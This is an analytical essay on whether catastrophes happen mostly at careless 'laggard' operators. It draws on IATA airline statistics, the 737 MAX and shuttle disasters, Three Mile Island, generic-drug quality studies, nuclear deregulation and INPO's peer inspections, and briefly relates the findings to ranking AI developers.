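Air India belongs to IATA, and every member that IATA can audit is on the registry. IATA almost certainly counted PSA as a registered airline too, because its figure for airlines off the registry is too low to include PSA's crash. Their fatality risk was 0.45 per million flights, or about 3.7 total losses in 8.2 million flights. The year's four fatal turboprop crashes, all at small operators, already add up to about 3.7. PSA's crash killed everyone on its plane, so including it would have raised the total to about 4.7.

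The Air India plane, a Boeing 787 bound for London, crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. According to The Week's *One year of Air India tragedy* (2026), investigators found that the fuel switches in the cockpit had moved to "cutoff" and the engines had failed. The engines had begun a restart sequence, but the plane was already too low to recover. A year later, the reason the switches moved was still in dispute. IANS's *AI-171 probe in final stage, report being finalised under international rules* (2026) reported in September that the final report was nearly ready and that the government had promised India's Supreme Court a sealed draft in October. A deliberate act, a slip and an electrical fault would each imply something different about how careful Air India was. If the aircraft was faulty, the manufacturer might be the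 less careful party, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

A PSA Airlines plane flying under the American Eagle name collided with an Army helicopter near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing all 64 people on the plane and three on the helicopter (Fortune, 2025). An audit of PSA would not have covered the helicopter's crew or route, or the air traffic controllers. The accident counts in PSA's statistics, but it is weak evidence about PSA's own standards.

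#### More than one year

A single year's deaths are a poor guide to safety. In 2024 the fatality risk at airlines not on the audit registry was 0.00, so practically all of that year's 244 deaths on board happened at registered airlines. Someone who saw only the 2024 figures might have concluded that registered airlines were less safe.

Five-year figures are steadier. IATA's summary puts the average fatality risk from 2021 to 2025 at 0.03 for its members and 0.12 for all airlines. Members made about 72 percent of the flights, so the other 28 percent accounted for roughly four fifths of the total losses. Some non-members, including PSA, are on the audit registry, so comparing members with non-members is not quite the same as comparing airlines on and off the registry. The averages still suggest that airlines outside the leading group had most of the worst crashes over those years, even though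 they had a minority of the deaths in 2025.

Accident totals also depend on which flights are counted. IATA leaves out aircraft with a certified maximum takeoff weight below 5,700 kilograms, which excludes many small commuter planes. Learmount's *Forty-five years of airline safety analysis* cites a Flight International count of 11 fatal accidents and 420 deaths in 2025, compared with IATA's count of eight accidents and 394 deaths on board.

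### Aircraft, airports and money

Rates vary far more between regions than between registered and unregistered airlines:

| Region of airline | Accidents, 2025 | Accidents per million flights, 2025 | Average, 2021–25 | Jets only, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 | 7.86 | 9.37 | 5.37 |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 4 | 2.74 | 2.26 | 0.77 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 5 | 1.77 | 2.02 | 1.25 |
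| North America | 16 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.21 |
| Europe | 11 | 1.30 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Asia-Pacific | 6 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 1 | 0.53 | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| North Asia | 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

African airlines had about six times the world's average accident rate in 2025, but they made only about 2 percent of flights, so they had only 14 percent of accidents. North American airlines had the most accidents, and their rate was ten times North Asia's, but few people would infer that American airlines are ten times as careless as Chinese ones. Only 8 of the year's 51 accidents were fatal, so an airline's accident rate is a weak measure of its passengers' risk of being killed.

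Aircraft type makes a large difference. Turboprops, which are often small planes serving short runways, had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, while jets had 1.03. IATA acknowledges that registered airlines mostly fly jets and unregistered airlines mostly fly turboprops.

If unregistered airlines operated every turboprop flight, and all airlines were equally safe when flying the same type of aircraft, a rough calculation gives registered airlines 1.03 accidents per million flights and the others about 2.39. The actual rates were 0.98 and 2.55, so in this extreme case aircraft type alone would explain nearly the whole gap.

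Reality is less extreme, since some registered airlines fly turboprops. Accident rates also differ among airlines flying the same type of plane. IATA members averaged 1.16 turboprop accidents per million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with 3.70 for all airlines. For jets, the averages were 0.78 for members and 0.98 for all airlines. African airlines' jets had more than five times the world's average rate. Engine type therefore doesn't explain the whole difference, but the raw comparison of 0.98 for registered airlines with 2.55 for unregistered ones exaggerates how much safer a registered airline is with the same plane.

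Airports may also explain some of the difference in accident rates. IATA judged that airport facilities contributed to 16 percent of the accidents in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near runways had probably turned some survivable accidents into fatal ones. Airlines can do little about these obstacles except refuse to fly to the airports that have them.

Investigators could help to separate these causes, but they often publish no final report where accident rates are highest. Only 19 percent of investigations into accidents in Africa between 2019 and 2023 had produced one, compared with 78 percent in North America. As a result, for many African accidents, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the airline, the airport or the aircraft was at fault.

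Wealth only partly explains differences in airline safety between countries. INFORMS's *Airline Passengers in Developing Countries Face 13 Times Risk of Crash* (2010) describes a study by Barnett in which the more economically advanced developing countries still had seven times the First World's death risk per flight. Within that group, places as rich as Singapore had about the same risk as poorer industrialising countries. Barnett wondered whether culture was responsible, perhaps because junior pilots in some countries were reluctant to challenge a captain. Those same countries then cut their risk by more than two thirds within a few years, far faster than a national culture is likely to change, and Barnett warned against cultural explanations for a gap that had almost closed.

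IATA also has an interest in the comparison, because it runs the audit. Its press release gives the accident rates on and off the registry without adjusting for aircraft type or region, and omits that the registered airlines had the higher fatality risk in 2024. Nothing suggests that the numbers are wrong, and IATA discloses the difference in aircraft in its slides. But careful airlines may be more likely to seek an audit, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the audit itself makes them safer.

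### Generic drugs from India and America

Two drug factories can make the same product, which allows a different kind of comparison. A generic drug is a copy of a medicine whose patent has expired. The FDA, the American drug regulator, treats approved copies as interchangeable and does not tell the public which factory made each one.

Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, identified the factories through a little-used database of drug labels. They then linked each drug to the FDA's database of adverse events, which collects reports of harm to patients. They matched drugs exactly on active ingredient, form (such as a tablet) and how patients take them. According to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, the study covered 2,443 drugs, of which 1,284 came from emerging economies (93 percent of them from India) and 1,159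 from advanced economies.

Drugs from the emerging economies had 54 percent more serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation, disability or death. Older generics accounted for the whole difference. In *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, Ball (2025), a co-author of the study, attributed this to price competition. As a drug ages its price falls, and buyers cannot tell a well-made copy from a poor one, so manufacturers compete by cutting costs. The study did not observe anyone cutting corners, but a gap found only in older drugs fits this explanation better than the idea that Indian factories cannot make good medicine.

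#### How far to trust the 54 percent

Reports of adverse events are messy data, because a patient may fall ill for reasons unrelated to the drug and many real reactions go unreported. Ball conceded that the data are imperfect but argued that random errors would hide a difference between countries rather than create one. That is a good argument about random errors, but systematic errors are harder to rule out. For example, a drug taken by more patients will generate more reports, so the comparison must adjust properly for sales. Prejudice against Indian drugs is a less likely explanation, because patients and doctors seldom know where a generic was made.

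Australia's drug regulator told The Medical Republic that it had not detected a safety problem with any single generic. This is consistent with the study, which found a difference across more than two thousand drugs. Such a difference can exist even if no single drug has a detectable problem.

The researchers caution against blaming India as a whole. In South First's *Indian generic drugs linked to 54 percent higher rate* (2025), co-author John Gray says that India has some good manufacturers and the United States has some bad ones. A national average cannot show which factories are careless. The 54 percent difference could come from a few very bad factories or from slightly lower quality at all of them. The FDA has quality risk scores for individual factories that might settle this, but it does not publish them.

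Inspection results may be a poor substitute for accident rates. The FDA has usually given Indian factories weeks or months of notice before an inspection, and American ones little or none. Ball described a working paper on a trial of surprise inspections in India. When inspectors arrived unannounced at factories that had previously been given notice, the odds of the worst inspection result rose by nearly 250 percent. Anyone relying on the earlier inspections would have mistaken some less careful firms for careful ones.

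The study covers only factories that are allowed to sell to Americans, so it leaves out firms such as Sresan, whose Coldrif syrup never left India. The gap between the best and worst makers worldwide is probably much larger than 54 percent.

Even so, a gap of this size can matter a great deal when the riskier group is large. South First puts India's share of American generics at nearly 40 percent. If it were exactly 40 percent, and all other generics were as safe as the American-made ones, Indian-made drugs would account for about 51 percent of the serious adverse events from generics. Indian generics could thus cause a majority of these events with a modestly higher rate because their market share is so large, whereas the riskiest countries in aviation had a small share of passengers and accounted for most deaths because their rate was extremely high.

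### Reactors sold to profit-seeking owners

Ball's explanation raises the broader question of whether commercial pressure makes operators less safe, and American nuclear power is an unusually good test of it. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept whatever they saved. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

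The economist Catherine Hausman compared the reactors that changed hands with those that did not, before and after the sales:

*effect of sale = change at the sold reactors − change at the unsold reactors*

Subtracting the change at the unsold reactors removes the effect of industry-wide changes, such as a new federal rule. This works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend had no reactors been sold.

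Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales. Her measures included fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation doses and "initiating events", which are unplanned shutdowns or power changes that signal a malfunction. The individual estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. In an earlier draft, Hausman (2011) concluded more cautiously that safety did not deteriorate and in some cases improved.

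The sold reactors also produced much more electricity, which makes corner-cutting look even less likely. Hausman suggests that both results have the same cause. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner selling at market prices loses a lot of money whenever it stops, and good maintenance prevents both stoppages and accidents.

Other economists have challenged the size of the improvement. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they regarded as errors in the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect on initiating events, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The sales do not appear to have made these reactors noticeably less safe, but the evidence that they made them safer seems fragile.

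The result may also depend on American conditions. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) studied market reforms and nuclear reliability around the world, and found that reliability improved greatly after reform in the United States and Canada but little or not at all elsewhere. Benson measured how much of the time reactors could run, not how safe they were, but Hausman's explanation links the two.

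Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly from a few years of data, so she had to assume that it rises and falls with smaller events. Her explanation also requires a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She adds that owners do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability, and that an owner about to close a reactor for good has less reason to repair it.

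Reactor owners and generic drug makers both wanted to save money, but reactor owners were more likely to lose sales through poor work. A badly maintained reactor breaks down or gets shut down, which stops sales at once, while the maker of a bad pill may never lose a customer over it because the pill looks like any other. Commercial pressure could make AI developers more careful or less, depending on whether customers and regulators can recognise an unsafe system and stop its developer from selling it.

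## Catastrophes at leading operators

Airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 59 percent of the accidents in 2025, though few of those were serious. Much worse accidents have happened at organisations with excellent engineers and a reputation for care. These accidents are the best evidence against the idea that catastrophes happen mostly at less careful operators, but they are easy to misread because an organisation's reputation tends to collapse as soon as it has a disaster.

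### Three Mile Island and the warning from Ohio

In 1979 the United States had more nuclear reactors than any other country, and its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was independent of the companies that built them. The utility Metropolitan Edison (Met Ed) operated one of the newest reactors, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March, the pumps that sent water to the unit's steam generators stopped. The steam generators could then no longer remove enough heat from the reactor's own cooling water, so pressure in the reactor began to rise. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to let out steam. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close,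 so the staff thought it was shut.

No instrument measured how much water covered the core. The staff relied on the level in the pressuriser, a connected tank, which stayed high even as water escaped through the valve on top of it. They worried that the tank would fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and about half the fuel melted, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*.

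The accident was a catastrophe for the reactor and the industry, but very little radioactivity escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and it found no detectable effects on health.

Eighteen months earlier, much the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977 a steam generator lost its water supply, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency water because the pressuriser looked full. But the reactor was at only about 9 percent power, and after about 20 minutes they realised what was wrong and closed a backup valve. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, later defended the Pennsylvania crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

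Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the company did not pass the warning on. In April 1978 an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility, raised a similar concern, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply. Relief valves had by then stuck open nine times at its plants, and it had not told its customers. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the Babcock & Wilcox engineer's warning could have prevented it.

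This is close to what happened with the RBMK's control rods, where the designers knew of a danger that the operators did not know about. The American industry had an independent regulator and many competing companies, but the warning still did not reach the operators.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing was one of the world's two leading makers of large airliners, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approved its designs, was probably the most respected aviation regulator. The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail.

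MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed that the nose was too high, the software pushed it down, and could do so again each time the pilots corrected it. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

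On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. Between the crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

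The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* blamed the 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote the report, but its central facts come from Boeing's and the FAA's own records. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), FAA managers had overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules, which would mean that following the rules was not enough to make the plane safe.

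#### Blaming the foreign pilots

Many people first suspected the airlines were at fault. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the committee, said that pilots trained in the United States "would have successfully handled the situation", according to the American Journal of Transportation. He called the FAA the "gold standard" and pointed out that American airlines had flown the MAX 57,000 times without a crash.

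The 57,000 flights without a crash are weak evidence. Even if the MAX crashed once in every 200,000 flights, a terrible rate for a modern jet, the chance of no crashes in 57,000 flights would be about 75 percent (e^(−0.285)).

Graves had a better case about Lion Air. The airline had been in ten accidents since 1999, and the European Union had banned it from 2007 to 2016. The day before the crash, another Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew may also have made recovery harder by flying too fast (Fortune 2019, citing the preliminary report).

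But Ethiopian Airlines had a good record. American pilots had praised its training, and it owned one of only four full 737 MAX simulators in the world, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *House Panel Lets Pilots, Airlines Discuss 737 MAX*. Chesley Sullenberger, the captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the same hearing that other crews were unlikely to have done very differently without knowing about MCAS. Ethiopian and an airline with a poor record had lost the same new model within five months, which suggested that the problem was in the aircraft.

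### Challenger and Columbia

NASA knew about the faults that destroyed two of its space shuttles. The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters were built in sections, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Hot gas had damaged some of these rings as early as the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, advised against launching in the cold, because cold rubber is stiff and seals slowly. NASA managers objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. Gas burned through a joint, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven crew.

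The engineers had struggled to prove their point. When they looked only at flights with damaged rings, they saw damage in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission added the flights without damage, and the pattern became obvious:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with damaged rings |
|---|---|---|
| 19°C or above | 20 | 3 |
| 17°C or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. Studies of careless operators make the same mistake if they leave out those that had no accident.

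In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing at roughly 800 km/h. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing from orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered through a hole in the wing, and another seven astronauts died. Shuttle tanks had shed foam on more than 80 percent of the flights for which investigators had usable pictures. Because those shuttles had returned safely, managers came to treat foam as a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about Challenger, called this habit the "normalization of deviance".

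NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. Engineers gave Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, estimates nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost 2 shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

No other country ran a comparable fleet, so nobody can say whether NASA was more careful than its peers. The two losses are evidence against assuming that a rich organisation full of excellent engineers will act on what those engineers know. Managers had warnings they could have heeded, however, so the losses do not show that care is useless.

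### Do complex systems fail whoever runs them?

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the presidential commission and developed a general theory from it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that several small failures will eventually combine into a disaster in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned for or can easily see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

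Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds parts that can fail or mislead people, as the valve light at Three Mile Island did. Perrow also doubted that any organisation could both leave people on the spot free to improvise, as complexity requires, and have them follow central instructions exactly, as tight coupling requires.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, thought that some organisations could run dangerous operations for years with very few serious failures. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a Californian nuclear plant, all of which had done so. These organisations put safety first, trained constantly, kept backups and looked hard for their own mistakes. They also changed how they worked when danger arose. A carrier is strictly hierarchical, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop a landing.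 The researchers' account became known as high-reliability theory.

The two theories make different predictions about laggards. Let *b* be the accident rate that remains however careful an operator is, *c* the extra rate that carelessness adds, and *s* the laggards' share of exposure. Then

*laggards' share of accidents = s(b + c) ÷ (b + sc)*

Suppose laggards do 20 percent of the activity, and carelessness adds nine accidents per million operations to the rate *b* that even the most careful operators have. If *b* is one per million, laggards have 71 percent of the accidents. If *b* is nine per million, their share falls to 33 percent, and as *b* grows it approaches 20 percent, their share of the activity. Perrow's theory implies that *b* is large in complex, tightly coupled systems, while high-reliability theory implies that it can be brought close to zero, in which case nearly all accidents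 would happen at laggards.

Perrow did not think most famous disasters were "normal" in his sense. He later described Bhopal, Chernobyl and Challenger as more ordinary failures, in which the people in charge had not tried very hard to be safe. So his theory gives less support than one might expect to the claim that care makes no difference.

#### Sagan's test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that seemed to count against Perrow, because the armed forces had discipline, money, constant training and many backups, and there had never been an accidental nuclear war. If high-reliability theory was right, their records should show few close calls, and they should have learned from the ones they had.

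Sagan found many close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at a base in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm, and pilots there prepared to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

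Another case showed how a backup can create a new danger. The US Air Force kept a nuclear-armed bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if communications with the base failed, the crew could check whether the Soviets had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these planes caught fire and crashed on the ice about 12 kilometres from the base. There was no nuclear explosion, but Sagan pointed out that if the plane had hit the base and a bomb had gone off, the result would have looked like the attack the plane was there to confirm.

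Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, partly because officials often hid or explained away their mistakes instead of learning from them. His critics could reply that all these incidents ended safely, and that people or backups stopped several of them. Both readings are reasonable, since a close call is evidence of danger and also of whatever kept it from becoming a disaster. Sagan also studied only one country's forces, so his work cannot show whether a less careful nuclear power would have had more or worse close calls.

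### Calling an operator careless after the accident

People judge the same conduct more harshly when it ends badly. Robert Caplan and colleagues showed this in a 1991 experiment with 112 anaesthetists, who reviewed cases of patient injury. The researchers wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the injury was permanent, the share of "appropriate care" ratings was 31 percentage points lower.

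Accident investigators always know the outcome, and they examine a failed operator far more thoroughly than anyone examines other operators, so they find a great deal wrong.

Blaming an accident on carelessness also comforts other operators. After Chernobyl, Western nuclear spokesmen assured the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they cited differences between the reactors but also repeated the Soviet story about reckless operators. INSAG withdrew most of that story in 1992, when few people outside the industry were still paying attention. Nikolai Steinberg (earlier spelled Shteynberg), who led the Soviet regulator's investigation, told the magazine that the world remembered the original version.

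The Western spokesmen were right about the reactors, since Western reactors did not share the RBMK's combination of faults and most had containment buildings. But an industry that blames an accident on bad foreign operators has little reason to ask whether its own designers are withholding warnings, as Babcock & Wilcox had a few years earlier.

Richard Cook and David Woods called this habit "distancing through differencing". They described a chemical fire at an American factory whose staff had known about a similar fire at one of the company's plants abroad. The staff had dismissed that fire as irrelevant because they considered the workers there less skilled and less careful.

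### Was the operator rated poor beforehand?

A fair test uses only judgments made before the accident. These judgments should compare the operator with its peers on the kind of hazard that later caused the disaster. For example, a low injury rate among office staff is weak evidence that the risk of an explosion is low.

#### Metropolitan Edison

Met Ed is an unusually good case for this test, because the NRC had been trying to rate every utility. Its staff scored plants on the number of rules they had broken and the number of mishaps they had reported, adjusting the rule violations for how long inspectors had spent looking. A score of zero was average and each point was one standard deviation, with negative scores being worse. The NRC's *TMI 1 Operating Experience* gives these results for Unit 1, the older reactor beside the one that melted:

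| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | 1976 | +0.3 |
| Mishaps from staff errors | 1976 | −0.9 |
| Mishaps from faulty procedures | 1976 | −2.2 |
| Overall score | 1976 | −0.4 |
| Rule violations | First half of 1977 | −0.7 |
| Inspectors' opinion of overall safety | 1978 | About 10th of 45 sites |

The NRC counted any score between −1 and +1 as average. Inspectors also considered Unit 1 safer than 12 of the 15 plants in its region. In 1978 they recorded 16 rule violations at Unit 1 and 17 at Unit 2, compared with an average of more than 21 for an operating reactor.

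Inspectors had rated Unit 1 highly, but after the accident the presidential commission found boron deposits more than a foot long hanging from its valves. A shift supervisor testified that at least 52 alarms had always been lit in Unit 2's control room. According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the commission found that Met Ed's training for control room operators had met the NRC's standards but that the standards were "shallow".

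The contrast may mean that Met Ed was always a bad operator and the ratings missed it. In *Licensee Regulatory Performance Evaluation* (1979), the NRC's staff worried that counting violations might not measure safety and that some inspectors were stricter than others. The NRC's head of inspection told Met Ed that the technical staff did not favour any of the three methods they had tried (Stello 1979). Alternatively, many other plants may have been just as bad. No commission searched the other 44 sites as thoroughly, so the evidence cannot show which explanation is right.

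Met Ed did not lag behind other operators on the overall ratings. Its score of −2.2 for faulty procedures was among the worst in the country, and poor procedures contributed to the accident. But anyone who singles out that score now is choosing it with knowledge of the accident.

#### Boeing

In early 2018 most people would have put Boeing near the top of its industry. The previous generation of 737s had one of the best safety records of any airliner. There had been warning signs, though. The FAA had grounded the 787 in 2013 because of battery fires, and in 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle several FAA cases about its compliance with safety and quality rules.

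In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who carried out certification work on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent reported undue pressure, but the House committee made this public only after the crashes. An outsider would still have rated Boeing a leader, but an inspector with access to its staff might have been less confident.

#### BP

The Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010 when cement at the bottom of the well failed to keep out oil and gas. The crew had misread a pressure test that should have revealed the problem, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, failed to seal the well. The resulting explosion killed 11 people, and the US government estimated that 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped.

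BP had a poor safety record well before this. In 2005 an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. In 2006 a corroded BP pipeline in Alaska leaked about 200,000 gallons of oil. The next year a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported serious safety failings across BP's five American refineries. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency proposed a record fine of $87 million because BP had not fixed hazards at Texas City. At the start of 2010 an observer could easily have seen that BP lagged behind other big oil companies on safety.

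The match with the disaster is imperfect, because most of this evidence concerned refineries, not offshore wells. The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work, and company managers were visiting on the day of the disaster to congratulate the crew. But the Baker panel had warned that BP was mistaking low injury rates for evidence that it had the risk of explosions and leaks under control. BP also shared responsibility with Transocean, which owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and Halliburton, which supplied the cement. The presidential commission on the spill saw the underlying problems as common to the industry, since other oil companies used the same contractors.

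So the test clearly identifies only one of the three as a laggard. Three famous cases are too few to estimate what share of disasters happen at laggards. A better study would rate every operator in an industry first, then record which ones had accidents. But these cases do show that disasters don't always happen at operators whose peers already knew they were careless. If regulators with full-time inspectors could not pick out Met Ed, people trying to rank AI developers from published policies may also misjudge which is the most dangerous.

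### Exposure and decline

Defenders of the laggard argument can answer that leaders have more accidents because they do more. This is partly true of American nuclear power, since if all countries were equally careful, the one with the most reactors was the most likely to have an accident. It doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes. Fewer than 400 of the planes were in service when regulators grounded them, out of more than 20,000 airliners worldwide, and two had crashed in under two years. Defenders who give this answer also abandon the stronger claim about laggards, because they concede that much of the risk lies with the leaders.

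Another answer is that standards at some leaders had already slipped. Many of Boeing's critics date its decline to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which, they say, finance counted for more than engineering. NASA came under pressure to launch more often with less money. Evidence supports both accounts, but signs of decline are easy to find at any large organisation after a disaster. The 2015 settlement and 2016 survey are more convincing than general complaints about culture because they came before the crashes.

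If this answer is right, carelessness did cause these disasters, and the laggard argument still holds in a modified form. But a list of laggards based on reputation would leave out some of the most dangerous operators. A leading operator that becomes careless can also do more damage than a small one, because others trust it. Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines bought Boeing's 737 MAX, and regulators around the world had largely relied on the FAA's approval.

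Leading operators may also limit the harm when they do fail. At Three Mile Island, half the reactor core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity. Chernobyl's reactor had no such building. The American and Soviet industries each had one of these accidents, but Chernobyl caused almost all of the harm.

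## Voluntary safety programmes in nuclear power and chemicals

The accidents at Three Mile Island and Bhopal hurt many companies that had nothing to do with them. American utilities spent decades struggling to build new reactors, and most of the public stopped distinguishing between chemical companies. Each industry responded with a programme meant to raise safety standards at every member company, including those that would not have raised them on their own. The nuclear programme has a much better reputation, but researchers have been able to test only the chemical one properly.

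### How INPO works

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that operates a US nuclear power station has belonged to it ever since. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), it then had 27 members and a budget of $81.6 million, mostly from their dues. Its system works like this:

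1. About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people inspects each station. Some work for INPO and others come from other utilities. They look at operations, maintenance, engineering and training, and watch the staff handle exercises in a simulator.
2. The team writes a confidential report, and the station gets a score from 1 (excellent) to 5, which means that its safety margin is substantially reduced. INPO tells the utility's chief executive the score in private.
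3. The chief executives also meet every year, where they learn how their stations compare with the others. INPO first prepared a set of indicators on every station for this meeting in 1983.
4. If a utility does not fix its problems, INPO's head takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort INPO can suspend the utility, though by 2007 it had never done so.
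5. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the utilities set up for themselves, reads the reports for anything that might make a station uninsurable. A suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance, which would make it hard to keep running its reactors.

INPO also circulates warnings about equipment failures and mistakes. Before 1979 nobody did this, which is one reason the lessons of the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. Unlike many industry bodies, INPO does not lobby for its members.

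INPO has no legal power. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, described it as a catalyst for peer pressure, while the NRC kept the power to fine a utility or close a plant. The NRC's resident inspectors must read INPO's report on their station, but they may not keep a copy or use it as grounds for regulatory action. They check that the utility has told the NRC about any serious safety problem INPO found.

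INPO officials told GAO that publishing the reports would make utilities defensive and less candid, and tempt them to aim only for the legal minimum. That is plausible, but secrecy also left the public less informed. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public warning about a hazard because INPO had already alerted the industry privately. In 1982 the NRC had also cut back one type of inspection, partly because INPO was doing something similar. Although GAO found no sign by 1991 that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, a good voluntary programme can give a regulator a reason to do less.

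### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. In December 1985 INPO concluded that the station's performance was getting worse and listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in how people did their jobs. The next month INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the utility's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low" and would not improve until the chairman personally acknowledged the need for change.

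The NRC seemed less sure about Peach Bottom. In its June 1986 annual report, it praised the station's well-qualified staff and their positive attitude to safety. In July it told a congressional committee that the plant was one of the ten most hazardous in the country.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the utility to shut both reactors. Operators had been sleeping on duty, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls. The utility drew up a reorganisation plan, but in January 1988 Pate dismissed it because most of the same managers would stay in the key jobs. He called the station "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". The utility's president resigned within weeks, and its chairman retired in April. The NRC proposed a $1.25 million fine for the company and smaller ones for 33 operators. By the time the NRC approved a restart in April 1989, the shutdown had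 cost the utility about $300 million by its own estimate.

Peach Bottom is a rare case of an inspector clearly identifying a laggard in advance, which the NRC's ratings had not done with Metropolitan Edison. But more than a year of private pressure from INPO did not fix the station. Pate's criticism had far more effect once the reactors were closed and the utility was losing millions of dollars a month. Peach Bottom had no accident, so nobody knows whether INPO and the NRC prevented one.

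### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, explains why competing companies would agree to such intrusive inspections. After Three Mile Island, utilities believed that another serious accident at any American reactor could finish the whole industry. The best-run utility was therefore a hostage of the worst-run one, and had a strong reason to care what happened there. Drawing on more than a hundred interviews, Rees described safety practice before 1979 as appalling and credited INPO with much of the improvement that followed.

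INPO's figures do show a dramatic change:

| US nuclear plants | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
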